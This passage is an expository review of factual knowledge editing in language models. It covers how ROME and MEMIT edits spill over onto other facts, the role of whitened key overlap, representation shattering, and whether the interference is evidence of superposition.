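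Takahashi and colleagues looked for the cause in the update itself. A ROME update pushes the layer's output in one fixed direction, and only the size of the push depends on the input. The average push was stronger for same-subject facts in all six models, but the gap varied widely, from 19.2 against 3.8 in the 6-layer random-graph model to only 5.9 against 4.7 in the 24-layer power-law model. In the 24-layer model, facts about other subjects received about 80 percent as strong a push on average, yet 99.8 percent of them kept their answers. The stronger push is consistent with same-subject facts changing more often, but it can't explain so large a difference by itself.

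### Well-connected subjects and fragile facts

Model accuracy tends to fall more after an edit to a subject with more links. Takahashi and colleagues compared each subject's number of links with the fall in accuracy after it was edited. In the power-law graph, the rank correlation was between 0.82 and 0.94, depending on the model. In the random graph, where the numbers of links vary less, it was between 0.26 and 0.33.

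Part of this correlation comes from the number of facts about each subject. If edits mostly damage facts about their own subject, a subject with forty facts can lose more of them than a subject with four. The result is a good reason to be careful when editing a fact about a country or a celebrity, but it doesn't show that each fact about a popular subject is more likely to be damaged.

Damage also tended to be greater when the edit moved the subject's hidden state further. The correlation was about 0.3 in the random graph, 0.64 and 0.71 in the two smaller power-law models, and −0.05 in the 24-layer power-law model. Because that last model had lost the most same-subject facts, the distance moved isn't a reliable warning of damage.

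The researchers then asked which of a subject's facts change, and tested three properties:

- **Relation similarity.** Facts that changed had relations whose vectors were more similar to the edited relation's, in all six models. The averages for changed and unchanged facts were 0.59 and 0.49 in the 6-layer random-graph model, but only 0.54 and 0.51 in the 24-layer power-law model. The two groups overlap heavily, so similarity shifts the odds without identifying the victims.
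- **Object density.** An object might be easier to displace if its vector lies in a crowded region, close to those of other objects. The paper describes this pattern as consistent, but the evidence is thin. One model showed the reverse, and in four others the gap was below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only the 24-layer power-law model had a sizeable difference (0.48 against 0.40).
- **Distortion.** This is the distance that the edit moves the model's final hidden state for a fact, divided by the distance that it moves the subject's hidden state. It was higher for changed facts in every model, for example 2.42 against 1.89 in the 12-layer random-graph model.

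Distortion is close to a restatement of the damage, although it looks like the strongest of the three. The subject's hidden state moves by the same amount whatever relation comes next, so for any one edit the ratio only compares how far the final states moved. An answer is more likely to change when the state that produces it has moved further. Calculating the ratio also requires the edited model, so nobody can use it to predict the damage before making the edit.

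All of these results come from one editing method and from small models of one design. The single-token names are also a limitation, because real names often span several tokens and a model uses the surrounding text to determine whom or what they refer to. In these three-token facts, the subject comes first and so has exactly the same key in every fact about it, which probably makes the contrast between subjects and relations as sharp as it can be. ROME edits to GPT-J showed the same contrast on EVOKE, so it isn't an artefact of the toy setting.

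### The distance between the old answer and the new one

In another synthetic experiment, a single edit could destroy most of what a model had learned, including facts about other subjects. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) arranged the same 2,048 entities in three rings, each in a different random order. Each ring had eight relations, one for each position up to four places away in either direction.

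When entities are arranged in a ring, some facts about their positions imply others. If B is one place clockwise from A, then A must be one place anticlockwise from B. The researchers trained a two-layer transformer on random walks through these facts and withheld some that could be inferred from others. Before any edit, the model got 94 to 99 percent of the withheld facts right, and 79 to 94 percent of questions that combined two relations in a new way. When the researchers projected its hidden states into a few dimensions, the entities formed a ring in the correct order.

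They then used ROME to insert false facts. The distance of an edit is the number of places between the old answer and the new one. The table gives the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, on facts from the training data. The first row covers the ring that contains the edited fact. The other rows cover a ring that the edit was designed neither to change nor to protect.

| Method and ring | 1 place | 2 places | 3 places | 4 places |
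|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, edited ring | 1.5 | 67.0 | 77.1 | 77.9 |
| ROME, other ring | 1.8 | 67.0 | 76.1 | 77.9 |
| MEMIT, other ring | 1.2 | 51.9 | 64.0 | 70.3 |
| AlphaEdit, other ring | 0.9 | 47.5 | 59.6 | 66.1 |
| PMET, other ring | 1.0 | 43.4 | 44.3 | 52.7 |

Moving the answer by one place did almost no harm, but moving it by two places made the model lose most of its knowledge. Accuracy fell just as far on the other ring, even though the order of entities there is independent of the edited fact. Even edits that corrected a mistake lowered accuracy on the other ring, by about 22 points with ROME and by 2 to 7 points with the three later methods.

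Nishi and colleagues attribute the losses to what they call representation shattering, in which the edit distorts the arrangement of all the entities in order to move one of them. They measure it with

R = ‖D\* − D‖ / ‖D‖

where D is a table of the distances between every pair of entities' hidden states before the edit, D\* is the same table afterwards, and ‖D‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. R is zero if every distance stays the same. For ROME, R was about twelve times as high after two-place edits as after one-place edits. Among corrective edits, it accounted for about 90 percent of the variation in lost accuracy (r² = 0.905).

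The link between distortion and accuracy loss is weaker across methods. Four-place MEMIT edits reduced the model's accuracy on the other ring slightly more than two-place ROME edits did, but caused only about a third as much distortion. For MEMIT, AlphaEdit and PMET, R also hardly rises after two places, and sometimes falls, while accuracy usually keeps falling.

The researchers argue that choosing a more distant answer comes close to intervening on the geometry. That would be evidence that the distortion causes the errors, though they don't claim to have proved it. But a more distant answer may also require a larger change to the weights, which could produce both the distortion and the errors without one causing the other.

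Crowding may explain why edits damaged facts about other subjects here but not in the experiment by Takahashi and colleagues. The ring model has to represent 2,048 entities in vectors with only 24 dimensions, whereas standard GPT-2 models have at least 768 dimensions and the other experiment had 200 entities. This explanation is a guess, because the two experiments also differ in training data, depth and the structure of the facts, and neither varied the number of dimensions while holding the rest fixed.

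The same trend appeared in a milder form in pretrained models. The months of the year form a ring in the hidden states of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to change answers to prompts such as "January is followed eight months later by the month of", moving the answer from September to August, July or June. They made 36 edits, in batches of four, for each distance between the old and new answers. As the distance grew, the ring became more distorted and the model's score on MMLU-Redux, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, gradually fell. The ring also became more distorted in Mamba 2.8B, a non-transformer language model.

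They also edited GPT-2 XL to move each of 25 European cities to another country. Choosing the country furthest away in the model's hidden states caused only about 15 percent more distortion, on average, than choosing the nearest, compared with a twelvefold increase in the synthetic model. Single ROME edits had also left GPT-2 XL's CounterFact neighbourhood score nearly unchanged, so the near-total losses in the ring experiment are a poor guide to what one edit does to a large model.

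### Predicting where an edit will reach

If two facts depend on the same weights, changing those weights for one should affect the other. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, turned this idea into a score that one can calculate before making an edit. For each fact, they compute the gradient of the probability of its answer, a list of how much that probability would change if each weight rose slightly. Their score, GradSim, is the cosine similarity between two facts' gradients:

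GradSim(x, y) = cos( ∇P(aₓ | qₓ), ∇P(a_y | q_y) )

Here x is the target fact, y is another fact, q is a fact's prompt and a is its answer. A score near 1 means the same changes to the weights would make both answers more likely, and a score near 0 means the two facts depend on the weights in unrelated ways.

Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B with ROME and MEMIT, using the RippleEdits benchmark. For facts that should change with the edit, the GradSim score correlated strongly (up to 0.85) with how well the edit carried over to them. The data fall into two clusters, which the researchers think correspond to successful and failed edits. The gap between clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim is only weakly related to the outcome within each one.

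For facts that should stay the same, they found no significant correlation. GradSim is therefore better evidence about ripple effects than about spillover. In Huang and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, gradient similarity was likewise associated with wanted changes for most methods but only weakly with unwanted ones.

Negation is a useful test because the answer expected from similar weights differs from the logically consistent one. After an edit that makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, both models also complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The plain and negated statements have very similar gradients, and the edit raises the new object's probability after both by nearly proportional amounts. The paper's abstract associates its failures with very low GradSim, but this failure occurs with high GradSim.

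In a related error, the edited model answers "Syria" instead of "Arabic" when asked which language DiCaprio speaks. For that question, the gradient for "Syria" was much closer to the target fact's gradient than the gradient for "Arabic" was. This may help explain the editing overfit that EVOKE measures, since the update raises the probability of the inserted word more than that of the word that should follow from the new fact.

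Edits can also spread too little. Qin and colleagues edited facts in one language in Baichuan, a Chinese and English model, then asked about the same facts in the other language. The edits usually failed to carry over, and the gradients for the two languages were almost unrelated, with most similarity scores near zero. At least by this measure, a sentence and its negation can be closer together in the model than a sentence and its translation.

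In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) found that the similarity between two facts' hidden states predicts how much editing one fact changes the output for the other, and does so better than GradSim. They took each hidden state at the last token of the fact's subject, in the last of the layers that causal tracing associates with factual recall. In tests of five editing methods and three models, with 1,000 pairs of facts per model, the rank correlation between this similarity and the change in output was between 0.70 and 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for GradSim. Editing one fact had little effect on the other when their similarity was below about 0.7, but the effect rose steeply above that.

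These figures probably overstate how well the method would work on an arbitrary pair. Baser and colleagues chose pairs that covered a wide range of effect sizes, which tends to raise a correlation. Their layer-by-layer analysis of the same pairs also gives lower values for Llama 3: 0.62 to 0.71, compared with 0.80 to 0.88 in the main results for the same measure of change.

The moderate correlations for GradSim needn't contradict the null result from Qin and colleagues, who tested for unwanted changes in facts close to the edited one. Baser and colleagues drew on 11,427 facts about 6,140 subjects. A score might distinguish nearby facts from distant ones without identifying which nearby facts will change. Baser and colleagues also counted changes in either direction, while Qin and colleagues tracked whether an answer's probability rose or fell.

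### Closeness in the model and closeness in meaning

Results from the synthetic graphs, the rings and the gradients all suggest that an edit's reach depends on how the model represents facts, and that logical connections between facts predict it poorly. Facts close to the edited one are more likely to change, whether or not they should. But the three studies measure closeness differently. Takahashi and colleagues compare facts by their subjects and relations, and Qin and colleagues by the weights their answers depend on. The ring experiment measures the distance between the old and new answers, so it mainly predicts how much damage an edit does rather than which facts it damages.

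Facts with related meanings often have similar representations in a model. According to *RippleBench* (2025), *unlearning* methods, which try to remove a whole topic from a model, lower accuracy most on questions close to that topic, and for nearly all methods accuracy recovers as the questions become less related. But facts can also be close in a model for less obvious reasons. In GPT-J, Baser and colleagues found that Kate Winslet's citizenship had a similarity above 0.7 with 1,257 other facts in their collection, and Audrey Hepburn's place of birth with 1,222. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 88 percent of its links joined facts about different subjects. These links predict which facts an edit might change, but the researchers didn't edit every fact to check.

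High similarity doesn't guarantee damage either. In GPT-2 XL, the facts about the capitals of Denmark and Sweden had a similarity of 0.88, but editing Denmark's capital to London changed the probability of "Stockholm" by only about 7 percent. Huang and colleagues found that unwanted changes were more frequent when the keys of facts that should stay the same were closer to the edited key, and especially when those keys were also close to one another. For facts that should change, moderate similarity worked better than very high similarity, perhaps because it is hard for a single update to give nearly identical keys different new values.

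## Why does changing one fact change others?

An edit like ROME's changes a layer's output for almost every key. To explain why long series of edits ruin a model, Hu and colleagues derived a short formula in 2024 for the size of each change. The formula depends only on how the keys are arranged, so one can calculate these sizes before making an edit.

### The change at another key

ROME replaces the matrix W with W + Λ(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ, where kₑ is the edited subject's key. Let δ be the value change, the gap between the value the editor wants and the value Wkₑ that the matrix returns now. Then Λ is δ divided by kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ. To find the effect on another fact, multiply the new matrix by that fact's key, kⱼ:

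W′kⱼ = Wkⱼ + p · δ

p = kₑᵀC⁻¹kⱼ / kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ

p is the whitened overlap. If p is 0, the other fact's value stays the same, and if p is 1, that value changes by as much as the target's. If p is negative, the value moves the opposite way. In the push that Takahashi and colleagues measured, δ is the fixed direction and p is the strength.

The vector p does not depend on the new object. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced this kind of update for image-generating networks in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, and they noted that its direction depends only on the edited key and the statistics of all keys. Moving the Louvre to Rome would therefore affect the same other keys in the same proportions as moving it to Tokyo, and only δ would differ. This fits the ring experiment, in which the distance between the old and new answers predicted how much damage an edit did.

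The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds whether or not the layer works as an associative memory. It also holds for MEMIT when it edits one fact in one layer. MEMIT's compromise between old and new facts makes every change smaller, but the ratio of the change at kⱼ to the change at kₑ is still p.

### What whitening corrects for

p is the dot product of the two keys after whitening, divided by the squared length of the whitened edited key. Whitening multiplies each key by C^(−1/2), which shrinks the directions in which keys are usually large and stretches those in which they are usually small, until the keys as a group are equally spread in every direction. Without whitening, which is equivalent to replacing C with the identity matrix, the neurons that are active for almost any text could make the dot product large even when the two subjects have nothing in common.

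Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores two facts, with keys (3, 1) and (3, −1). The keys have a cosine similarity of 0.8. C is the diagonal matrix with entries 18 and 2, and the first entry is larger because both keys are large in the first coordinate. Whitening divides the first coordinate by √18 and the second by √2, which gives (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These vectors are perpendicular, so p = 0, and an editor can change either fact without affecting the other.

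Now add a third fact with the key (3, 0). C becomes diag(27, 2), and the terms for an edit to the first fact are:

- kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ = 9/27 + 1/2 = 5/6 for the edited key itself
- kₑᵀC⁻¹kⱼ = 9/27 = 1/3 for the third key, so p = 0.4
- kₑᵀC⁻¹kⱼ = 9/27 − 1/2 = −1/6 for the second key, so p = −0.2

The edit therefore moves the third value by 0.4δ and the second by −0.2δ. The first two keys are the same as before, but two dimensions are now too few to keep all the keys separate. The table shows the effect of editing each key in turn.

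| Edited key | kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ | Change at (3, 1) | Change at (3, −1) | Change at (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 5/6 | δ | −0.2δ | 0.4δ |
| (3, −1) | 5/6 | −0.2δ | δ | 0.4δ |
| (3, 0) | 1/3 | δ | δ | δ |

The effects of overlap aren't symmetric. Editing the first fact changes the third by 0.4δ, but editing the third changes both of the others by the full δ. The third fact's key, (3, 0), lies halfway between the other two, so it has no direction of its own that an edit could use.

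### Why some interference is unavoidable

A general rule covers both the two-key and the three-key case. It comes from standard least-squares algebra and is this text's own derivation, not a result from Hu and colleagues. Write h for kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ, the denominator of p, and suppose that C is the sum of kⱼkⱼᵀ over all n stored keys. Then

Σ (kₑᵀC⁻¹kⱼ)² = kₑᵀC⁻¹ (Σ kⱼkⱼᵀ) C⁻¹kₑ = kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ = h

where the sums run over every key, including the edited one. Dividing by h² shows that the squares of all the overlaps add up to 1/h. The edited key's overlap with itself is 1, so for the other keys

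Σ p² = 1/h − 1

In the example, h is 5/6 for the first key, so the formula gives 0.2, which matches 0.4² + 0.2². For the third key, h is 1/3, so the formula gives 2, which matches 1² + 1².

Statisticians call h the leverage of a data point. It lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the fitted matrix's output for that point depends on the point's own value. A ROME edit gives the same matrix as changing the stored value by δ/h and refitting the matrix. When h is 1/3, the stored value has to change by 3δ to move the output by δ, and the excess changes the outputs for other keys.

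If the keys span d dimensions, their leverages add up to d, because the sum equals the trace of C⁻¹C. The average leverage is therefore d/n. When n = d, every h must be 1 and no edit interferes with any other stored fact, even if the original keys are far from perpendicular. When n exceeds d, the average falls below 1 and some edits must interfere. The average of 1/h is at least n/d, so the sum of squared overlaps, averaged over edits, is at least n/d − 1. Editing a particular fact can still leave the others unchanged if its key lies outside the span of the other keys.

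This rule fixes the total but not how it is divided among the keys. If n is much larger than d and all keys have similar leverage, the typical overlap is about 1/√d. GPT-J has 16,384 neurons in each MLP, so the overlap would be about 0.008, and an edit would change each of the other values by less than 1 percent of δ. Such small changes would rarely alter an answer. Interference does harm mainly when a few keys have much more than an equal share of the total, or when the effects of many edits add up.

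### Many edits

Each new edit adds its own term. After a series of edits, the value at an unedited key kⱼ has moved by

Δⱼ = Σ p(i, j) · δᵢ

Here i runs over the edits, p(i, j) is the whitened overlap of the i-th edited key with kⱼ, and δᵢ is the gap between the i-th new value and what the matrix returned for that key just before the edit. For a fact that was edited earlier, only the later edits count, so the most recent edit is exact and the oldest has accumulated the most interference.

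Hu and colleagues write that the interference accumulates linearly and tends toward infinity. Linear growth requires the terms to point mostly the same way. But overlaps can be negative, and different edits push in different directions, so many of the terms may cancel. If the terms have equal length and independent directions, their total grows only with the square root of the number of edits. At the typical overlap of 0.008, the total would be about 0.08 of one value change after 100 edits and 0.8 after 10,000. Yet Hu and colleagues report that ROME and MEMIT degrade severely after dozens or hundreds of edits. By this rough estimate, small, evenly spread overlaps don't explain that on their own. Either some overlaps are much larger, or the value changes share a direction, or the value changes grow as the edits proceed.

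Growing weights are probably part of the explanation. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of making edits one after another. If each edit ignores the earlier ones, the weights can grow in proportion to the number of edits, as long as the keys and value changes stay bounded. If each edit also protects the keys of earlier edits, growth is at most logarithmic. The paper also derives an update that gives, after every step, the same matrix as solving for all the edits together, and that keeps weight growth within a fixed limit. In experiments, the weights grew most sharply just before a model collapsed. Larger weights can also make the keys and value changes larger, which would make the weights grow further.

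With this joint solution, Qwen3-8B still gave the new answer for 91.3 percent of its CounterFact edits after 10,000 of them. Its score on the MMLU knowledge test was 70.5 percent, compared with 72.5 percent after the first 1,000. Editors that ignored earlier edits degraded the models within a few hundred. The keys of a model overlap whichever rule an editor uses, so overlap alone doesn't doom the model, and it is too strong to call superposition the fundamental reason for the failure. Spillover remained, however. The locality score on CounterFact was only 11.3 percent after 1,000 edits and fell to 8.8 percent after 10,000. (These figures start at 1,000 edits, so they don't show how much the first thousand cost.)

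### Overlaps in eleven models

Hu and colleagues measured overlap in eleven real models, using 128 facts chosen at random from the CounterFact facts that all the models complete correctly. They recorded each subject's key in every layer, at the last token of its name. They estimated C from Wikipedia text and then calculated p for every ordered pair of facts. The models were three sizes of GPT-2, three of Pythia and two of Llama 2, plus GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

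Every layer of every model had nonzero overlaps. Their distribution had a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, so most pairs barely overlapped but a few overlapped strongly. A peak near zero would be expected even from random keys, whose overlaps are typically only about 1/√d. The peak is therefore weak evidence for Hu and colleagues' interpretation that models tend to store facts in perpendicular directions but lack the space to do so fully. Whitening removes the directions that keys have in common, so for the same reason it isn't surprising that most of the whitened keys in the last layers of the two Llama 3 models were at angles close to 90 degrees. The heavy tails are more informative, because random keys wouldn't produce them.

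Overlap was weaker in larger models. The table shows this for the first layer (layer 0) and includes the paper's most quoted pair, the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky.

| Model | p, editing Mayakovsky | p, editing Bukovsky | 20th-highest p among all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
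| GPT-J | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

Some of this trend follows from size alone. An MLP in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons, so the typical overlap between random keys would be about 0.018, more than twice the figure for GPT-J.

The paper's formal evidence for a trend uses kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are relative to its spread. Hu and colleagues take higher kurtosis to mean weaker overlap. Across eight models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, kurtosis tended to rise with model size within a family, though it was lower in Llama 2 than in some much smaller models from the other families. It was also higher in early layers than in late ones.

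That reading is doubtful because kurtosis doesn't measure how large the overlaps are. Multiplying every overlap by ten leaves it unchanged. A few extreme pairs can also determine it almost entirely. In layer 0 of GPT-J, 14 of the 16,256 values of p were 1.00 and the next highest was 0.13. If those 14 values were 1 and all the others were 0, the kurtosis would be above 1,000, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. The falling values in the last column of the table are better evidence that overlap shrinks with size, though they cover only one layer in each of four models.

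### Two Vladimirs

Hu and colleagues conclude that facts with high overlap are closely related in content. For example, Mayakovsky and Bukovsky were both native speakers of Russian. The researchers predict that if an edit in this layer changes Mayakovsky's native language to French, the model will also give French for Bukovsky.

But the two names also end in the same letters, besides sharing a language, and Hu and colleagues take each key at the last token of the name. Most of the other top pairs in GPT-J also have similar endings: Pierre Trabaud and Patrick Rambaud, "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", "Afghanistan" and "Kingdom of Afghanistan". In one pair with an overlap of 1.00, both statements have the University of Washington as their subject, so they must have the same key.

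GPT-J's design probably explains why these values are exactly 1.00. In each layer, the attention module and the MLP process the same input in parallel, and the model adds no position information to that input. The layer 0 MLP therefore processes each token without information about the words before it, so any two subjects that end in the same token have identical keys there, whatever they refer to. The next pairs on the list also fit this explanation, since "Windows 2000" overlaps with "Honda S2000" (0.13) and "Final Fantasy X" with "Honda CBX" (0.12).

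The case illustrates the formula well, but it is weak evidence that the model links two Russians because of the facts it stores about them. The case also concerns a layer that editing methods don't normally change. MEMIT edits later layers of GPT-J, where several rounds of attention could already have brought in the first part of the name.

Overlap between keys in deeper layers seems to follow meaning. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for places where Llama 2's key was close, after whitening, to the key of a CounterFact subject, excluding places where the text named the same subject. For the basketball player Michael Jordan, the closest match was at the name "Kobe" in a sentence about career assists. For the BMW Z3, it was in a passage about the Toyota Celica, and for the American football player Emmitt Smith, in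 a list of baseball pitchers. The matched words occur in similar kinds of text, though they don't end alike.

### Does overlap predict which answers change?

The formula gives the change in one layer's output. Later layers also affect whether the model's answer changes, so measuring how well p predicts spillover requires an experiment.

Hu and colleagues don't show that the overlap measure p predicts behavior. In their only behavioral test, they edit GPT-J repeatedly with ROME and track the model's confidence in unrelated facts, which declines until the model forgets them. This shows that damage accumulates, but the test doesn't compare high-overlap facts with low-overlap ones. The prediction about Bukovsky is also untested, because the case study lists overlaps but gives no answers from an edited model.

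*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) also supports this idea in the extreme case, where the overlap is close to 1. The paper used MEMIT to make two edits to GPT-J, either to the same subject or to different ones. When both edits were to the same subject, their keys had a cosine similarity near 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often. The formula predicts this for edits made one after the other, because with p = 1 the second edit changes the first fact's value by the full δ and so replaces it.

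There is also evidence that the effect increases gradually with similarity. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) edited a model with an addressable memory, changing a single row of the memory in each edit. The model routes facts to separate groups of weights called experts. Among other facts routed to the same expert, about 5 percent changed when the cosine similarity of their hidden states to the edited fact was below 0.2, 21 percent when it was between 0.2 and 0.4, and 50 percent when it was between 0.4 and 0.6. Random unrelated facts hardly changed. These percentages don't apply to ROME edits of GPT-J, because both the model and the editing method were different.

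The closest test in ordinary models comes from Huang and colleagues, who found a link in GPT-J between close keys and unwanted changes. But they measured closeness by plain cosine similarity without whitening, and they describe the pattern as correlational because they didn't vary closeness themselves.

In the 24-layer power-law model of Takahashi and colleagues, facts about other subjects almost always survived a push nearly as strong as the one that changed most facts about the edited subject. Some facts evidently survive a large change in one layer's output, which is hard to reconcile with a simple link between push and damage. Survival may depend on how much more likely the right answer was than the alternatives before the edit, and on whether δ points toward anything that the rest of the sentence makes plausible. A direct test would be to calculate p for many facts, make the edits, and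 compare p with the change in each answer.

### When overlap is useful

An edit also needs overlap to work on wordings other than the editor's. In the image networks that Bau and colleagues edited, a user pasted a hat onto one horse and marked the heads of a few others. The edited model then drew hats on horses of many shapes and poses, because similar parts of different images have similar keys. *TANSAR* (2026) makes the same point about memories for language models. Related facts in a modern system have correlated keys, whereas the classical analysis of how much an associative memory can hold assumes random, nearly perpendicular ones. The correlation lets an edit carry over to paraphrases, but it also causes crosstalk between facts.

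A good edit therefore needs a whitened overlap near 1 for every way of referring to the subject and near 0 for everything else. Yan and colleagues found that Llama 2's keys meet neither condition. When they rephrased a subject, for example as "Republic of Slovenia" instead of "Slovenia", the whitened similarity to the original key generally fell from 1 to below 0.4, and sometimes to the level of random keys. Adding a long unrelated passage to the prompt lowered the similarity less, to between 0.2 and 0.9. ROME edits worked on all of the original prompts, 89.8 percent of those with a long passage and 61.0 percent of those with a rephrased subject. Raising the overlap for rephrased subjects is only safe if it doesn't also raise the overlap for other subjects. Kobe Bryant's key, for example, may already be closer to Michael Jordan's than the keys for some of Jordan's own alternative names are.

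## Is the spillover evidence of superposition?

Spillover is only weak evidence of superposition, because it has at least three other possible causes. The most common kind, damage to other facts about the edited subject, could occur even in a network with a separate dimension for every feature.

An edit changes a layer's output at another key by p · δ, where p is the whitened overlap and δ is the value change. Superposition could explain why p isn't zero, but so could a resemblance between two subjects or the order in which a model reads a sentence. If δ is large enough, even a small p can alter an answer.

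### Four possible causes

Superposition would cause spillover through crowding. A network with more features than dimensions has to give some unrelated features overlapping directions, so an edit aimed at one of them also changes others. If crowding is the main cause, the damaged facts should look arbitrary. Which features overlap would depend partly on the random initial weights, so two models trained on the same text from different starting weights should lose different facts. Edits to wider layers should also do less damage, because those layers have more room for features.

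Facts can also overlap because they share meaning. Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant were both basketball players, and a network that represents this property will use it for both, however many dimensions the network has. If this kind of overlap causes the spillover, an edit should do the most damage to facts similar to the edited one, and separately trained models should tend to lose the same facts.

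A third possibility is that the key is too broad. If it identifies the subject rather than one particular fact about it, an edit applies the same change to everything the model has stored about that subject.

Finally, the value change may be larger than necessary. ROME optimizes the new value to raise the probability of the new object, and it can go well past the smallest change that would have worked. If this causes the spillover, the wrong answers should often be the new object itself, and a smaller value change should do less damage even with the same keys.

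| Cause | Facts most at risk | Would a retrained model lose the same facts? | Effect of a wider layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding | Unrelated ones | Mostly not | Much less damage |
| Shared meaning | Similar ones | Mostly yes | Somewhat less damage, if the model draws finer distinctions |
| Broad key | Others about the same subject | Yes | Little or none |
| Oversized value | Any that the other causes expose, and any in text that mentions the subject | Depends on the other causes | Little or none |

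These causes can act together. Crowding, shared meaning and a broad key all raise p, and an oversized value multiplies whatever they produce.

After an edit changed the Louvre's location to Rome, the model also said that Obama was born in Rome. This probably didn't require any overlap between the keys for the Louvre and Obama. The prompt mentioned the Louvre, so the new value was already in the hidden states, and a strong value is enough to explain the error because attention could carry "Rome" forward to the end of the sentence about Obama.

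It can't explain everything, though. The 12-layer power-law model of Takahashi and colleagues replaced most of the lost answers about the edited subject with a third entity, not the new object.

### One key for every relation

The prompts "The Louvre is located in" and "The Louvre opened in" are identical up to the word "Louvre". A GPT-type model processes text from left to right, so the keys at that word are identical in every layer. The whitened overlap between the two facts is therefore exactly 1, and an edit to the museum's location adds the full δ to both.

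The model processes the relation later, when attention at tokens such as "is located in" or "opened in" retrieves information from the subject's hidden state. The layers after that turn the information into a city or a year. An edit to the city can leave the opening year alone only if δ changes the information retrieved for the city and leaves the rest unchanged.

ROME's objective does little to preserve other facts about the subject it edits. Its penalty covers only what follows "The Louvre is a", not the museum's opening year, architect or director. Changes in those facts therefore don't show that the network was unable to keep them separate from the edited one. Superposition may still contribute, since the directions for a city and a year could overlap in the residual stream, which has fewer dimensions than the MLP has neurons. But that overlap would be between values, and overlap between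 keys is not evidence of it.

This argument fits the strongest pattern in the data. Edits in the synthetic graphs damaged facts about the same subject far more than facts with the same relation, and EVOKE shows the same contrast in GPT-J. Even a network wide enough to have one neuron for each feature would compute identical keys for the two Louvre prompts.

Changing the word order of prompts is an easy way to test whether broad keys cause most of the damage. In "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", the relation comes before the subject, so the key can depend on the relation. If broad keys are the main cause, a subject's other facts should survive more often in prompts worded this way. The difference may be small, because ROME averages the key over random prefixes to make the edit work whatever comes before the name.

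### Interference without superposition

Hu and colleagues make the much stronger claim that superposition exists in a model if and only if lossless editing is impossible. A layer with two neurons is enough to show that this doesn't hold for features in the usual sense.

Suppose one neuron is active for Russians and the other for poets. There are two features and two dimensions, and the features are perpendicular, so there is no superposition. The layer stores facts about three people: a Russian who isn't a poet, with key (1, 0), a poet who isn't Russian, with key (0, 1), and a Russian poet, with key (1, 1). The sum of the keys' outer products is

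C = [[2, 1], [1, 2]]

and the whitened overlaps follow from it:

| Edited person | Change for the Russian | Change for the poet | Change for the Russian poet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | δ | −0.5δ | 0.5δ |
| Poet | −0.5δ | δ | 0.5δ |
| Russian poet | 0.5δ | 0.5δ | δ |

Editing any one person's value changes each of the other two people's values by half of δ. The edits interfere because three keys have to fit into two dimensions. Such interference would occur in any linear memory with more keys than dimensions, whatever the keys represent.

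Superposition can also occur without interference. Elhage and colleagues' toy network represents five features as a pentagon in two dimensions. If a layer with those five directions stored facts about only two subjects, whose keys lay along neighbouring directions, whitening would make the keys perpendicular and p would be zero. Superposition is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an edit to interfere.

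Hu and colleagues could reply that each subject's key is itself a feature. Overlapping keys would then be superposition by definition, and the equivalence would hold only because of how they use the word "feature". This reading has some support, since a large enough network might well dedicate a neuron to one famous person or ship, which is what Elhage and colleagues require of a feature. Cammarata describes a neuron for Donald Trump and another for the *Titanic*. The training text names far more people, places and products than there are neurons in one of GPT-J's MLPs (16,384), so if each of them counts as a feature, the model must represent them in superposition.

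But this wouldn't tell us which facts an edit will damage. The directions for two Russian poets might overlap because the network ran out of room, or because both are Russian poets. The lists that Hu and colleagues published point mostly to resemblance. They give the twenty largest overlaps in the first layer of each of four models. In 79 of the 80 entries, the two subjects are related or their names end alike, as with Mayakovsky and Bukovsky. The exception is Internet Explorer 6 and the Honda CB550 motorcycle, with an overlap of 0.07 in GPT-J, though both names end in a number.

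Several pairs also recur from model to model. Hu and colleagues found that some points of interference stay the same across architectures and training texts, and took this as a sign that the facts are closely related. This counts against crowding as the source of those overlaps, since arbitrary packing should produce different pairs in different models. However, the four models split text into tokens in essentially the same way, which would favour the same pairs in the first layer. The lists also don't cover the thousands of smaller overlaps, where crowding is more likely to show up.

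### What the trend with model size can show

The best evidence for Hu and colleagues' view is that most pairs of keys barely overlap, and that overlaps tend to be closer to zero in larger models. In the first layer of GPT-J, a few pairs still overlap completely, but the rest are closer to zero than in the GPT-2 models. A network short of space might well keep most facts nearly perpendicular and separate them further when it had more neurons. The small overlaps alone prove little, since random keys would also barely overlap, but a shortage of space does predict that overlaps shrink as models grow.

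Shared meaning could also make overlap shrink as models grow. Cammarata trained improved versions of the image model InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks represented broader concepts, not combinations of unrelated ones. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger network had separate neurons for specific kinds. If language models behave similarly, a small one might represent the Nokia N70 and the Nokia N80 mainly as Nokia phones, while a large one might represent what distinguishes them. The two phones' representations would then overlap less in the large model, even though neither model had packed unrelated features together.

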